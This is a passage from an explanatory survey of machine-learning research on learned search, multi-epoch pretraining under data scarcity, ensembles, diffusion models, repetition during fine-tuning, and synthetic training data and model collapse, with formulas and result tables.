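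When a method that needed less compute was available, networks learned that instead. In a second version of the task, Finzi and colleagues generated 512-symbol sequences from random Markov chains over eight symbols. They gave the network some of the chain's probabilities and hid the rest. The networks first learned to use the given probabilities, then learned to estimate the missing ones from the symbols seen so far, which takes much less compute than testing every possible set of probabilities. So even with ample compute, a network may not learn to search if simple counting gives the same predictions.

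### Chess games with the final position first

The position-first format in Finzi and colleagues' chess experiment also makes a network work backwards, from the final position to the moves. In theory, the order makes no difference to the total loss, because

P(moves) · P(position | moves) = P(position) · P(moves | position)

An ideal predictor with unlimited compute would therefore do equally well in both orders. The trained networks, which had 1 million to 160 million parameters, predicted the position-first games less well but extracted more structure from them. Networks trained on eight steps of rule 30 showed a similar asymmetry in loss. They reached the ideal loss when predicting forwards but not backwards.

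The extra structure helped the networks evaluate chess positions but not solve puzzles. Finzi and colleagues further trained networks with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each task. In the evaluation task, the network sorted positions into nine classes, from heavily losing to heavily winning, as judged by the chess program Stockfish. The researchers think the position-first networks were better at evaluation because inferring the moves had forced them to represent the board in more detail.

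The layout of the new tasks may explain part of the difference. The evaluation inputs began with a position, as the games did in the position-first training, while the other networks had seen positions only at the end of a game. Both groups were familiar with the format of the puzzles, which came as sequences of moves. An evaluation task that gave the moves first would help show how much the layout mattered. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure the networks learned, not its kind, so the higher value doesn't show that they compared several possible histories of a game.

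### Does more compute lead to search?

Path-finding is a more direct test of planning, because the model must choose a route through a network of points. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models could learn to plan such routes without writing out their reasoning, when training rewarded only the final answer. Tiny transformers learned to plan up to three steps. The vastly larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt.

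Once a model had learned a five-step strategy, it could extend it to up to eight steps. The models could carry out longer plans than they could discover in training. Xu concludes that longer plans may need explicit teaching or written-out reasoning, which people can monitor. A larger model does more computation per input, but in this study a huge increase in size added only a few steps of planning.

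In these experiments, networks with too few computation steps per input often learn shortcuts or collections of heuristics. More steps can make a step-by-step rule learnable, especially if the training data show the intermediate states or the network reuses its layers. Search becomes useful when the task requires comparing possibilities and no method that needs less computation will work, but even then the network may not learn it. The experiments therefore don't show that more compute is enough to produce search.

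Finzi and colleagues expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data at any realistic budget, unlike in rule 54, where more compute eventually led to a simpler program. A much shorter program for natural data might exist in principle, such as a simulation of the basic laws of physics, but no real computer could run it for long enough. Chess has a similar gap between short programs and practical ones. A short program could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a much more limited search and a network of tens of millions of parameters.

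## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

AlphaZero could generate new games for as long as its computers ran, but language models train mostly on text that people have written. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining (the first, general stage of a language model's training) grows about fourfold a year. A developer with more compute than text can train a larger model or train for more epochs on the same text. Either can lower the loss, but either can also make the model overfit if taken too far.

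### The value of a repeated token

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly text loses value as a model trains on it repeatedly. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs. Training for a few epochs did almost no harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that trained once on 178 billion tokens.

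To turn such results into a formula, they assumed that each pass over a token teaches the model a fixed fraction of what it has yet to learn from that token. Each repeat is then worth slightly less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), the whole training run is worth one epoch on D′ fresh tokens, where

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

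The constant R* sets how slowly the value of repeated text decays, and its best-fit value was about 15.4. For four epochs, R is 3 and D′ = U(1 + 15.4 × 0.177) = 3.73U, almost as good as having four times as much unique text. For 40 epochs, R is 39 and D′ = U(1 + 15.4 × 0.921) = 15.2U. Going from four epochs to 40 therefore takes ten times the compute but gives only about four times the effective data.

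The table applies this to a corpus of a billion tokens, using the data term from their version of the Chinchilla formula. That term, 1488/D′^0.3527, is the part of the loss due to limited data.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh epochs | Average value of a repeated token | Data term | Data term if all tokens were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 91% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
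| 40 | 15.2 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% | 0.37 | 0 |

### When more epochs raise the loss

In this formula D′ keeps rising toward 16.4U, so the predicted loss levels off and never goes up. But real models overfit, and Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their own runs, including runs of 44 epochs. They left most such cases out of the fit and expected better regularization to prevent the problem. No value of R* could have made the formula fit the worst cases, where the loss ends higher than after a single epoch, because D′ is never smaller than U. In Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), this happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a matching one-epoch run.

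Two scaling laws from May 2026 repair this by adding a term for overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to one-epoch runs, used it to predict longer runs as if every token were new, and studied the error. The actual loss was too high by an amount that grew with the number of repeats. It grew faster for larger models and for smaller sets of unique text. The simplest version of their law is therefore

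L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

where P is the only new constant. Each extra epoch reduces the third term by less than the previous one did, but adds the same amount, P · N/U, to the last term. Eventually the addition exceeds the saving and the loss rises. In their most flexible version, each further epoch also costs more than the one before.

The overfitting term in Bryant and Liu's law does not depend on the length of training. They predict the lowest loss reached during a run, assuming a developer would keep the model from the point where loss was lowest.

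Under the 2023 law, most additional compute should go to more epochs, whereas under the law from Lovelace and colleagues, it should go to larger models and fewer epochs once the budget is large enough. To compare the laws, the researchers trained the model that each one predicts to be best for a budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The 2023 law's model, with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, reached a loss of 2.96, compared with 2.88 for their own law's model, with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs.

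### Larger models and the number of useful epochs

Is four epochs a general limit? Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition depends mainly on one quantity,

z = R · N/U

which is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. They compared each repeated run with a run on fresh text that used the same compute. For models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and up to 16 epochs, the extra loss was about 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte of text. A 300-million-parameter model that trains for four epochs on a billion tokens has z = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so repetition costs it 0.018 bits per byte. For a 30-million-parameter model with the same training, the cost is only 0.0015.

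With a fixed amount of text, larger models should stop training after fewer epochs. On a billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after about 4. When each model instead had unique text in proportion to its size, the best number of epochs stayed close to 4 on web text.

Models that went through each part of the corpus several times in a row had a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than models that went through the whole corpus on each pass. Models also tolerated less repetition of computer code than of books, which are less predictable.

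Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which made their models more prone to overfitting. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the overfitting coefficient P fell by about 70 percent. The number of useful epochs therefore depends partly on the training recipe.

### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were fixed and compute were unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, although the Chinchilla ratio would suggest only 10 million for that much text. With standard settings, the loss eventually rose with more epochs. It also rose with model size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even with the best number of epochs for each. The lowest loss with standard settings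 was about 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay, the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each weight update) together for every model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Larger models now did better throughout the tested range, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. This gives 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters and a limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

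The researchers lowered the limit further with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same text with different starting weights and data orders. To predict a token, the ensemble averages its models' scores for each possible token. As the researchers added 300-million-parameter models, the loss fell toward an estimated limit of 3.34, and its distance from that limit was roughly inversely proportional to the number of models. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

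The best settings for a single model differed from those for a member of a large ensemble. More epochs and weaker weight decay reduced the ensemble's limit to 3.27, although they made each member overfit more. The researchers then increased both the number of models and the size of each.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving compared with the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75, best found | – |
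| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43, estimated limit | 2.29 times |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34, estimated limit | Not given |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27, estimated limit | Not given |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17, estimated limit | 5.17 times |

A data saving of 5.17 times means that the standard recipe would need about a billion tokens to match the loss the combined recipe reaches with 200 million. That figure is extrapolated, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The largest ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a saving of 3.75 times. The estimated saving stayed above fivefold at up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest corpus they tried.

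Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Kim and colleagues avoided this through *distillation*, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of the generated text and the original 200 million tokens. The best single model of that size trained only on the original text had a loss of 3.57. The ensemble reached 3.32 and the student reached 3.36, keeping 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

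The student's success shows that a network with 300 million parameters had room for a much better solution than the one it learned from the original text alone, so its size was not the limit. Nor was a lack of information in the text, because the teachers had seen only the same 200 million tokens.

Weight decay helped small networks replace memorized sums with a rule, and strong weight decay may favor general solutions in these experiments too. But it would also lower the loss if it only kept models from fitting the unpredictable part of the text. Kim and colleagues measured only loss and benchmark scores, so their results don't show which explanation is right. On three benchmarks of basic science and physical common sense, their best ensemble was on average about 9 percent better than their best model without strong weight decay.

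### Why ensembles can train for longer

Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that may explain why ensembles succeed. The theory concerns data in which any one of several features is enough to identify most examples. In such data, it predicts that a single network tends to learn only one of these features, but networks with different starting weights may learn different ones, so an ensemble has more of them. If this applies to text, each model in an ensemble has an incomplete set of heuristics, and averaging fills some of the gaps. Nobody has checked whether the members of these ensembles learned different features.

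A second explanation needs no assumption about features. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, divide the error into a part that all the models share and a part that differs from model to model. For an average of K models, the expected squared error is

C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/K

where C_self is the squared error of one model and C_cross is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. If C_self is 1.0 and C_cross is 0.6 (invented values), four models together have an error of 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. With infinitely many models the error would be 0.6, because averaging cannot remove mistakes that every model makes.

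They then calculated how both parts of the error change during long training in a simplified mathematical model with as many parameters as training examples. The shared part stays bounded. The part that differs between models grows in proportion to the square root of training time, and this growth makes a single model overfit. An ensemble averages most of this part away, so its members can often train for longer. The best training time grows in proportion to K, grows as K^(2/3), or levels off, depending on the structure of the data.

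In theory, members of a large ensemble should overfit more than a model that works alone. The theory covers a much simpler kind of model than a transformer, but Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models. On 10 million to 100 million unique tokens, the loss of a single model was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Averaging several models reduced the rise and moved the best stopping point later. With the same training compute, averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width.

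In October 2026, Baron, Berman and colleagues, in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out when an ensemble is worth its compute. They began with a flaw in earlier recipes, which kept weight decay the same at every scale. For such a recipe, the scaling law from Lovelace and colleagues predicts that on 100 million tokens, loss will eventually rise with more compute, even when that compute is used optimally. In Baron, Berman and colleagues' own setup, the recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 operations.

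The remedy was to change the settings with scale and to allow ensembles. From experiments with 110 combinations of data, model size and training length, they found that the best weight decay is proportional to

U^(−0.870) · N^(0.398) · (R + 1)^(0.660)

Doubling the number of epochs raises the best weight decay by 58 percent, and doubling the amount of unique text lowers it by 45 percent. Using this rule with ensembling gave a loss on 100 million tokens of 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20, the largest budget tested. Tuning the settings without ensembling only delayed the rise in loss.

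Ensembling helps only when data are very scarce relative to compute. According to Baron and colleagues, training a second model on a text of U tokens becomes worthwhile at about 14,000 · U^1.9 operations. For 100 million tokens, that is about 2 × 10^19 operations, or about 7,000 times the compute of a Chinchilla-style run on the same text. Below that budget, a single model with well-chosen weight decay makes better use of the compute.

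### Predicting tokens in random order

An ordinary, or *autoregressive*, language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its prediction tasks are the same in every epoch. A *masked diffusion* model's tasks change because the training program hides tokens at random each time. For each training sequence, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. When no text is repeated, masked diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

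Diffusion models outperform autoregressive models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. The autoregressive models did better with little compute, but the diffusion models overtook them once they began to overfit. With 100 million unique tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 epochs, while the diffusion models did best at 500 and showed no sign of overfitting.

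The researchers fitted the 2023 formula to the diffusion models and got an R* of about 500, compared with 15 for autoregressive models. By these estimates, 100 epochs on the same text are equivalent to about 91 epochs of fresh text for a diffusion model, but only about 16 for an autoregressive one.

They attribute the advantage to the random order of prediction. A model that has memorized how to continue a passage from its beginning can still learn by predicting the first words from the last. They tested this explanation by altering the text on each pass for autoregressive models, and the results supported it. Chai and Xiong found a related effect when they split the same text into tokens differently on each pass. This raised the loss with up to four epochs of training, when there was little overfitting to prevent, but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs.

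The size of diffusion's advantage is less certain. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both diffusion and autoregressive models, far below the values that Kim and colleagues found best for autoregressive models with too many parameters for their training text. A better-regularized autoregressive model would probably have overfitted later and narrowed the gap.

### Repeating text after the model has forgotten it

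If repeated text is less useful because the model remembers it, it should become useful again once the model has forgotten it. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, tested this idea with a 100-million-parameter model by comparing its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on new text. The model's advantage on old text was greatest about 150 million tokens after it had seen that text, and mostly disappeared after another 1 billion to 5 billion tokens. When an epoch was 4 billion tokens long, repeated text lowered the loss as quickly as new text did.

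This result fits the idea that forgetting is the cause but does not prove it. With 4 billion unique tokens and 100 million parameters, each extra epoch adds only 0.025 to z, so the formula from Chai and Xiong, which does not involve forgetting, also predicts almost no harm from the first several repeats.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept 800 million tokens of mathematics fixed and added different amounts of web text. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked after about 30 epochs with 50 million tokens of web text and after about 175 with 800 million. Adding 50 million tokens lengthened each epoch by only 6 percent, but it made the model much more accurate than training on mathematics alone. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the variety of the added text matters as well as the spacing it puts between repetitions.

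Added variety may also change which skills a model learns. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English text with Python code, its average score on language tasks did not fall, and its scores on two tasks, one of them a reasoning test, rose sharply. The researchers suggest that code teaches models to keep track of a changing state over long passages, which ordinary prose may require less often.

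### Heavy repetition of a small share of the text

The evidence so far comes from loss and benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) also examined a mechanism inside their models. They repeated a small subset of the data many times, rather than the whole corpus, and mixed it with text that the model saw only once. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens in total. In the main series, 90 percent of these were unique and 10 percent came from the repeated subset.

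Repeating part of the training text did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when a subset equal to 0.1 percent of its total training tokens was repeated about 100 times. Its loss on new text was then nearly as high as that of a normal model with 340 million parameters, although 90 percent of its training text was unique. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny subset very many times did little harm.

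Hernandez and colleagues suspect that damage peaks when the model can memorize the subset but needs much of its capacity to do so. Consistent with this, the peak coincided with the loss on the repeated text approaching zero. But capacity may not be the whole explanation. If memorizing each of the 100 million tokens takes 4 bits (an assumed figure) and each parameter stores 3.6 bits, as Morris and colleagues measured, the subset would fill only about a seventh of the model, yet the loss rose as much as if the model were less than half its size.

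Repetition harmed copying more than the model's overall performance. A transformer can copy from earlier text with an induction head, the mechanism that Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov-chain networks. If "Vernon Dursley" appears in a story and "Vernon" appears again later, the induction head finds the earlier mention and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. This works just as well for made-up names, so it is a general rule and not a memorized phrase.

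The researchers tested copying by repeating the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times and measuring the loss. To test the mechanism more directly, they gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured *prefix matching*, which is how strongly the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

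When only 3 percent of the training data was repeated, at the most damaging number of repeats, the overall loss rose by no more than it would have if the model were 15 percent smaller. But some models copied text only as well as normal models a third of their size, and prefix matching fell by 32 percent on average. A normal model predicts each copy of a paragraph better than the last, but at the worst point, these models stopped benefiting from extra copies.

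Damage to induction heads is a plausible cause of the poor copying, but it does not explain all of it. Copying suffered disproportionately at every share of repeated data tested, while prefix matching suffered disproportionately only at the smaller shares. The two kinds of damage occurred together, but the measurements do not show that one caused the other.

In the experiments by Nguyen and Reddy, networks did not learn to copy when they could recall the answers from their weights. Something similar may have happened here with the repeated subset, although copying still helped the models predict the unique text. When Hernandez and colleagues trained the damaged models further on other data, the models forgot the repeated subset but still did worse than models trained from scratch.

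This evidence does not apply directly to training on a whole corpus for a few epochs. By Chai and Xiong's measure, z is about 0.6 for four epochs on a whole corpus with 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. For the repeated subset in the 800-million-parameter model, z is 99 × 800/100, or about 790. The repeated-subset experiment is closer to the common practice of repeating small, high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, within a much larger mixture. Muennighoff and colleagues did not test for induction heads, so we don't know whether moderate repetition of a whole corpus damages them slightly or not at all.

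### Many epochs on a few reasoning examples

After pretraining, developers often *fine-tune* a model on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. For reasoning models, these examples are problems with long written-out solutions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that repeating examples at this stage can be much better than using a wider variety of them.

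In one experiment, researchers kept the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those updates used. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was 12 to 26 percentage points more accurate after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. The tests were two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

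The model showed the usual signs of severe overfitting after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. It predicted every token of the training solutions correctly, and its loss on other solutions of the same kind had risen substantially. But its average accuracy on the benchmarks was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent after one epoch on 51,200 examples. It had also lost less general knowledge than models trained on more examples.

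Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly draws out skills the model already has from pretraining. One finding that supports this is that repetition made models more likely to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch completed only 24 percent of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 epochs completed about 89 percent. An unfinished answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning, so much of the gain in accuracy may come from learning when to stop.

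The solutions also did not need to be correct. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers. The model scored 29.3 percent on the science questions, compared with 23.4 percent after training on correct solutions, and did about equally well on the mathematics either way. If the examples had been teaching new methods, wrong answers should have done more harm. However, the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have made them better practice.

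The benefit of repetition usually stopped growing once a model had memorized the training solutions. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then got worse, with its average accuracy falling from a peak of 29 percent at 8 epochs to 12 percent at 128. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause of the advantage as an open problem.

Memorizing the 400 solutions takes very little of the model's capacity. They contain at most 4 million tokens, which at 4 bits each would fill less than a thousandth of a 7-billion-parameter model, based on the capacity per parameter Morris and colleagues measured. The model also begins with general skills from pretraining, while the models Hernandez and colleagues studied were still developing theirs. These differences could explain why memorization accompanied better reasoning in the fine-tuning experiment and worse copying in the pretraining experiment. But Kopiczko and colleagues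 examined only their models' outputs and predictions, so it is still unknown whether fine-tuning changed the underlying reasoning mechanisms.

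## Language models trained on synthetic text

A developer with spare compute but too little text can also use a language model to write new training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what it takes to train a model of the same size on that token.

Some synthetic text restates a real document, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Researchers call this *rephrasing*. A model can also write a new document from little more than a topic, such as a textbook chapter based on a few keywords. Finally, developers can train a model on unfiltered samples from an earlier model, as they do when distilling an ensemble.

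Synthetic text may add only more examples, or it may also add more kinds of tasks. For example, a hundred paraphrases of a recipe give a model more practice at predicting prose about that recipe, while a word problem about doubling the quantities also requires arithmetic.

### Can processing text add information?

Information theory seems to rule out any benefit from synthetic text. Let W be some facts about the world, X the text people have written about them, and Y any text computed from X alone. The *data processing inequality* states that

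I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W) is the number of bits that X reveals about W. However cleverly a program rewrites a news report, the result cannot reveal more about the event than the report did.

Finzi and colleagues accept the inequality but point out that it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could work out the processed version, Y, from the original data, X, and would gain nothing from seeing Y. A neural network often cannot do this, so it may learn something new from Y. AlphaZero's training program and the rules of chess are both short, yet running the program produced megabytes of learned weights.

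They tested the idea with three cellular automata. Each training example contained a random row of 64 cells and the row that the automaton's fixed rule produced from it after 48 steps. The programs for the three automata were almost identical and took the same compute to run, but the networks learned very different amounts from their output.

Rule 15 inverts the row and shifts it one place to the right at each step, so after 48 steps the original row reappears, shifted by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and there was almost nothing else to learn. Rule 30 produced rows that were effectively random for the networks, and their loss did not improve. Rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and structure. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity (the structure a learner with limited compute can extract) was high.

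Computation can therefore create structure for a network to learn, but it can also create noise. Finzi and colleagues recommend transformations that have no simple, fast inverse. This criterion excludes rule 15 but not rule 30, so it does not guarantee useful data. The number of steps also matters, since networks learned to predict rule 30 when it ran for only eight steps. Rule 54 shows that more examples of a single task can contain a lot of structure without increasing task diversity.

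### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on synthetic text comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens following each block. These continuations became the training set for the next model, which wrote the training set for the one after that, and so on.

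Performance on real text got worse over the generations. The researchers call this *model collapse*, and their theory predicts that rare events disappear first. Suppose that an expression makes up a fraction q of the text and each generation consists of M independent samples. The probability that the expression never appears in a generation is

(1 − q)^M

If an expression occurs once in a million samples and each generation trains on a million samples, the chance that a generation's training data omits it is about 37 percent. A model that exactly fits data without the expression gives it a probability of zero, so no later generation can recover it.

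In the experiment, the generated text increasingly consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. It also included a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced, as later models learned the errors of earlier ones. Generating text by searching for high-probability continuations, instead of sampling at random, probably sped up the loss of rare text.

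If rare skills depend on rare text, collapse removes the same skills that a small corpus lacks. The number of examples stays the same while task diversity shrinks. But performance fell only slightly in a second version of the experiment, in which each generation's training set included a random 10 percent of the original data. That version also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

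### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse happens because each generation's data replaces the data before it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. Larger training sets only partly explain this result, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic set grew at the same rate.

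A simple linear model explains the difference. Each generation introduces a new random error. If the i-th batch of data makes up 1/i of the training set, its error has weight 1/i and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The table gives the total in units of the first model's error.

| Training data for each generation | Squared error added by generation i | Total after 10 generations | Total after unlimited generations |
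|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data, fixed size | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| Only the newest synthetic data, growing in size | About 1/i | About 2.9 | No limit |
| Real data and all synthetic data so far | At most 1/i² | At most 1.55 | At most π²/6, or about 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this limit applies well beyond linear models.

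The experiments leave some room for concern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, which may therefore have contained few rare events for later models to lose. In a similar experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept all the data, and details such as glasses faded from the generated faces.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its mathematical model, mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Collapse is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, and both results can be true. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that training on a mixture leaves a lasting disadvantage compared with training on the same total amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser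 and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. By their reading, perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment rose at first, then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. That is an increase in loss of about 0.12 to 0.41, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply, so the survey is not neutral, but it too treats the disappearance of rare data as a real threat.

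For a developer who is short of text, the useful comparison is between real text alone and the same real text with synthetic text added. Comparing synthetic text with an equal amount of real text does not help this developer, because that extra real text does not exist.

### Rephrasing when web text is plentiful

Most large studies of synthetic pretraining data have not limited the supply of real text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They generated the synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter model, which rephrased web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters.

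Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. With one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. A mixture with 33 percent textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with 67 percent never did.

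The web text in this study was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning it up. The question-and-answer format added a new task but did not give a lower loss than prose, perhaps because the researchers measured loss on ordinary text, which contains relatively few questions with answers.

Results differ when models are judged on benchmarks instead of loss. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare formats for synthetic text. In their standard test, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Models trained on documents rewritten as mathematics problems averaged 15.3 across 12 benchmarks, and those trained on documents rewritten as tables with a question averaged 14.8. Models trained on the best ordinary web text averaged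 13.8, compared with 13.1 for documents rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. Scores peaked when 60 to 80 percent of the tokens were synthetic, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues found best for loss.

These results suggest that new tasks help more than new wording, but some of the gain may come from practice with the test format. The table format raised the score on one reading-comprehension benchmark by nearly 19 points while lowering scores on tests of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the two effects.

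Variety within a format also seemed to matter. One generator, Qwen3, followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000, while another, SmolLM2, wrote a complete solution only 68 percent of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 76 percent of Qwen3's outputs began with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings in 10,000 outputs. The generators may differ in other ways, so this only suggests that variety was the cause.

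Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to create FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours. The largest rephrasing effort they cite, Nemotron-CC, covers two trillion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI of its own product, reports that models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters scored an average of 2.0 to 3.1 points higher with that product than with Nemotron's synthetic data.

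### Rephrasing when real text is scarce

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) studied true data scarcity by giving models only a tenth of the text needed to meet the Chinchilla ratio. A generator with about a billion parameters either rephrased each document or reformatted it, for example as a question with a reasoned answer. Yu and Xiong trained the generator to write well, stay faithful to the source and produce text that the current model had not yet learned, and they updated the generator whenever the model stopped improving.

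The table shows the results for a model with 400 million parameters and 800 million tokens of real text. The middle column gives the amount of new real text that would have produced the same accuracy in a single epoch.

| Training text | Equivalent amount of new real text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated | 6.6 billion tokens | 46.8% |
| Real and rephrased text | 11.8 billion | 48.1% |
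| Real and reformatted text | 14.3 billion | 48.6% |
| Real, rephrased and reformatted text | 34.1 billion | 50.3% |
| 48 billion tokens of different real text | 48.0 billion | 51.2% |

Leaving out rephrasing mainly hurt the prediction of how a passage continues, while leaving out reformatting hurt knowledge and common-sense reasoning. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 58.6 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for one trained on the same number of tokens of new real text. That advantage may partly reflect the choice of tests, because the researchers decided which text was most useful by using a collection of instruction-following tasks, which resemble benchmark questions more than web pages do.

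Measuring loss on ordinary web text avoids this problem. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, returned to the setting of 200 million real tokens and a 300-million-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B rephrased each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times, producing about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens. Training on this text lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. The benefit had almost stopped growing by 32 versions per document.

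Joining a document and its synthetic versions into one long "megadoc" raised the data saving further, to 1.64 times. The best order put the original last, so the model had to reconstruct a detailed document from less detailed versions. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised the saving to 1.80 times. These methods add tasks that the separate documents lack, such as using information from far back in the text. They also let the model train for five times as many steps before overfitting. When the number of steps was limited, their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

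A major objection to both studies is that the generators were trained on far more text than the students. The Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much as the student's real text. The student might be learning information from the generator's training data instead of getting more from its own documents. A developer that has already used all the available text has no generator trained on more text.

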